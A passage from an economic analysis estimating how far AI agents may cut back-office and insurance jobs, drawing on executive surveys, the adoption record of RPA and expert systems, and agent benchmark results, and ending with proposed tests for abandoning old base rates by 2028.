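This estimate uses the middle value of 0.61 for savings. Exposure for a whole company should be below 0.5, because many employees don't work in offices, so the estimate assumes a range of 0.25 to 0.5. The 0.7 percent that large US companies expected in 2026 then implies that 2 to 5 percent of the exposed work comes under scaled use that year. The 1.2 percent that US executives expected over three years implies 1 to 3 percent a year. Scaled use of RPA among Deloitte's respondents rose from zero in 2016 to 13 percent in 2020, or about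 3 points a year. Executives were therefore forecasting that AI would spread into real work at about the speed of RPA, or a little slower.

This calculation assumes that the expected job losses equal the labour saved. If executives also expected AI to bring in new business that would require new staff, they must have expected more automation than the calculation implies.

The question Yotzov and colleagues asked may also have hidden large cuts. The lowest of the five answers executives could choose was a fall of more than 5 percent, which the researchers counted as 7.5 percent. Eight percent of companies chose it. If those companies expected to shrink by an average of 20 percent, the overall forecast would be a fall of about 1.7 percent instead of 0.7. British executives have also become more pessimistic. They expected a fall of 0.8 percent early in 2025 and 1.4 percent less than a year later.

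Yotzov and colleagues defend the forecasts by showing that executives in their panels had accurately predicted their own companies' sales and employment a year ahead. That is a good record, but it covers total employment in ordinary years. Insurers' own plans were also fairly accurate until 2025, when insurers did not foresee the fall in the industry's payrolls.

The forecast for clerical jobs is the part closest to back-office work. Baslandze and colleagues report that executives expected the share of employees doing routine clerical work to fall by more than 2 percentage points by 2028, and by more than 2.5 in finance. A fall of this size across a company can be a bold forecast for its clerical jobs. If a quarter of a company's staff are clerks and total staff stays the same, a fall of 2.5 points removes a tenth of the clerical jobs in three years, a rate that would remove about 30 percent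 in a decade. Between 1999 and 2018, only about 15 percent of US occupations shrank by 25 percent or more a decade.

Ergo plans to cut about 1,000 jobs by 2030, according to *Are insurers cutting jobs before AI proves its value?* (Snape, 2026). It will probably come close, because a company controls its own headcount. TechInformed reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of data entry keyers to fall by 26 percent from 2025 to 2035, and attributes the decline to a mix of AI, mobile data capture and software that reads documents. The Bureau forecast a similar fall of 24.6 percent for 2012 to 2022. It tends to underestimate steep declines, so 26 percent is more likely to be too low than too high.

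### Do agents escape the old limits?

The main objection to applying these base rates to agents is that they come from different kinds of software. Expert systems need if-then rules, and RPA needs screens whose layout doesn't change. Agents need neither, so if those requirements were what held back the older software, its record is a poor basis for forecasts about agents.

The most direct evidence on rules comes from *Benchmarking Agents in Insurance Underwriting Environments* (Dsouza, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers worked with qualified underwriters to invent a small-business insurer with its own guidelines and database. They gave 13 AI models 300 tasks, such as deciding whether the insurer would consider an applicant, which other policies to offer, and what limits and deductibles to set. The model assisted a simulated underwriter who gave out only a little information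 at a time. In one of the harder tasks, the model had to determine whether an applicant counted as a small business by translating a current industry code into its 2012 version and then looking up the right threshold.

The best model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered 90 percent of the tasks correctly, and the weakest two answered 30 percent. These models were from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. But when the researchers ran the two best models up to four times on the same tasks and measured how consistently they were right, correctness dropped by about 20 percent.

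Company-specific rules caused many of the mistakes. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, was right almost every time when general knowledge suggested the correct answer, but 66 percent of the time when the insurer's own rules made the answer surprising. The best model's accuracy dropped only from 92 to 88 percent. Two small OpenAI models often recommended types of insurance that the fictional insurer did not sell.

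Agents don't need anyone to turn a company's rules into if-then statements, but they still need those rules to be written down and up to date. Many offices have undocumented exceptions known only to senior staff, and agents have the same problem with these as expert systems do.

Agents have also become much better at using screens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of a new model, reports that the model scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and took about 40 minutes per task. The previous model scored 65.7 percent and took about 75 minutes. On AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists among its tests of professional work, the score rose from 18.1 to 41.4 percent. These gains considerably weaken the second half of the old limits, although an office would still have to deal with the tasks that fail.

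Long assignments remain harder for AI agents. In July 2026, PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* reported an overall success rate of 26.2 percent. It found that agents often handled a single question well but then failed to carry the answer through a multi-step process. According to Bove (2026), in *MIT created duplicate AI workers to tackle thousands of different tasks*, a separate MIT study tested AI on thousands of work tasks and found that its results were mostly just "minimally sufficient".

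The Remote Labor Index shows how fast such figures can change. It contains 240 real freelance projects representing more than 6,000 hours of work, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, and human judges compare each AI result with a professional's. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent matched the professional on 15.8 percent of projects, up from 2.5 percent less than a year earlier. Most of the projects involve work like design, video and 3D models, and they average 25 hours each. The scores are therefore weak evidence about tasks like changing an address on a policy, and the sixfold improvement is more relevant than the level.

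The same article shows a risk of estimating exposure from test scores. The researchers built an automated judge and tuned it to agree with people on older models, but it overstated the success rate of two newer models by a factor of two to three. A forecaster who relied on it would have started from an exposure figure that was far too high.

### Time saved and staff needed

How much labour an agent saves depends on more than its accuracy, because someone may still have to check its work. Suppose an underwriter takes 20 minutes to evaluate a case by hand and 5 minutes to review an agent's answer. If 90 percent of the answers are right, 100 cases take 500 minutes to review and 200 minutes to redo the mistakes, which is 65 percent less than the 2,000 minutes they took by hand. If 70 percent are right, the saving is 45 percent. But if the underwriters don't trust the agent and evaluate every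 case again, as many did with earlier underwriting software, the work takes 2,500 minutes however accurate the agent is. In this example, raising accuracy from 70 to 90 percent saves less time than getting underwriters to stop evaluating every case again.

Field studies have found large savings on particular tasks and much smaller effects on employment. Yotzov and colleagues cite research in which generative AI made customer-support staff at a software company much more productive, and a Danish study that found chatbots had almost no effect on workers' earnings or employment as of 2024. They also cite an analysis of US payroll data, which found that generative AI had reduced employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations by 16 percent relative to other workers. That result fits the expectation that companies will mostly cut hiring.

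Baslandze and colleagues asked the finance executives how much AI had raised output per worker in 2025, and separately how much it had changed revenue and employment. Comparing the answers gives a rough estimate of how much of the perceived saving reaches a company's accounts. Executives at small companies put the gain in output per worker at about 1.7 percent, but their revenue and employment answers imply about 0.55 percent, a third as much. At large companies, the figures were 2.1 and 1.05 percent, or half. The researchers think the rest will probably come later, since companies spend time learning and experimenting before revenue rises. So far, though, the share of savings achieved is at or below the low end of the range for earlier IT projects.

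Companies' planned spending also did not suggest heavy use. The median large company in the survey expected to spend $300,000 on AI in 2026, or $258 per employee, mostly on subscriptions and services. In the four-country survey, 69 percent of companies used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Estimates of how many businesses use AI at all also vary widely. Yotzov and colleagues note that a US Census Bureau survey found 18 percent of businesses using it in December 2025, while McKinsey found 88 percent of organisations using it that year.

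Evidence from insurers is thinner, because they have announced job cuts more often than measured savings, and the cuts are a poor substitute for measurements. Snape reports Gartner research in which about 80 percent of organisations that had tried autonomous systems had reduced their workforce. The rate was almost the same among those with strong returns as among those with modest or negative ones. Some may be cutting staff to pay for the technology, or because they expect it to work later. Insurers' hiring plans also conflict with the idea that agents were already doing much of the work. Early in 2026, according to Claims Journal, insurers expected the most job growth in technology, claims and underwriting.

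### Which terms change

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports raising exposure, because agents can work with letters, guidelines and changing screens that earlier software could not handle. The underwriting test suggests a value of about 0.7 for work in which an agent assists a person and has to be right repeatedly. Success rates of 26 to 41 percent on long, unsupervised tasks suggest a lower value for that work for now.

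The case for changing the other terms is weaker. Scaled use should rise somewhat, since RPA users blamed their difficulty in scaling on variation between processes, which agents handle better. But Gill found that expert systems fell out of use mostly for managerial reasons, which a better model does not remove. No evidence yet supports raising the savings term. Workload could even grow faster, since Baslandze and colleagues found that productivity gains from AI were associated mainly with developing products and reaching customers, both of which bring in more work.

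The next table uses the earlier middle values of 0.61 for savings and 1.05 for workload growth. The third row is based on a guess that removing the old technical limits might let agents halve the gap between past scaled use and complete use, raising scaled use from 0.28 to 0.64.

| Assumption | Exposure | Scaled use | Change in jobs over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as earlier software | 0.5 | 0.28 | −4% |
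| Agents raise exposure only | 0.7 | 0.28 | −8% |
| Agents raise exposure and halve the gap in scaled use | 0.7 | 0.64 | −24% |
| Agents can do everything, but spread like earlier software | 1.0 | 0.28 | −13% |

The last row is the most useful for judging claims based on test scores. An agent that could do every task in the office would reduce jobs by 13 percent in five years if companies adopted it and realised savings as they did with earlier software. Anyone forecasting that half of all back-office jobs will disappear by 2031 therefore has to explain why adoption and savings will change, not just list what agents can do.

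A reasonable reply is that the terms are not independent. Companies abandoned expert systems partly because the people who maintained them left. A sufficiently capable agent could maintain itself, document a company's unwritten rules, and check another agent's work, so greater capability could also raise scaled use and savings. If exposure, scaled use and savings all reached 0.9, the formula would give a 72 percent fall in jobs. The record doesn't rule this out, because no earlier technology could help install itself. The surveys from late 2025 and early 2026 show no sign of it in the typical company, but they were conducted before several much stronger models came out.

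### When to drop the old base rates

Better test scores would justify changing only the exposure term. A forecaster would have reason to abandon the other base rates only if offices produced results that would be unlikely under those rates. Several such results could be measured by about 2028.

Survival is the easiest to check. If agents fall out of use at the same rate as expert systems did, about half of those in regular use at the end of 2025 will be gone by the end of 2028. Researchers could list a few hundred of them now, including unsuccessful ones, and call the owners in three years, as Gill did. If four in five were still running, the expert-system rate would clearly not apply to agents.

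The test of scaled use is whether agents handle more than 43 percent of a common process, such as policy changes, across a broad sample of insurers. A survey to measure this would have to count the work agents do instead of the number of agents, keep the same definition from year to year, and include companies with no relationship to a vendor or consultant.

Savings would show up in productivity. Output per hour in US insurance grew by 0.7 to 5.0 percent a year from 2022 to 2025. Several years in a row of growth above 5 percent, with output still rising, would be hard to explain without a large change in how insurers work. A continued fall in payrolls would be weaker evidence, since it could have other causes. It would be stronger evidence if it spread to property and casualty insurers while they were handling more policies and claims.
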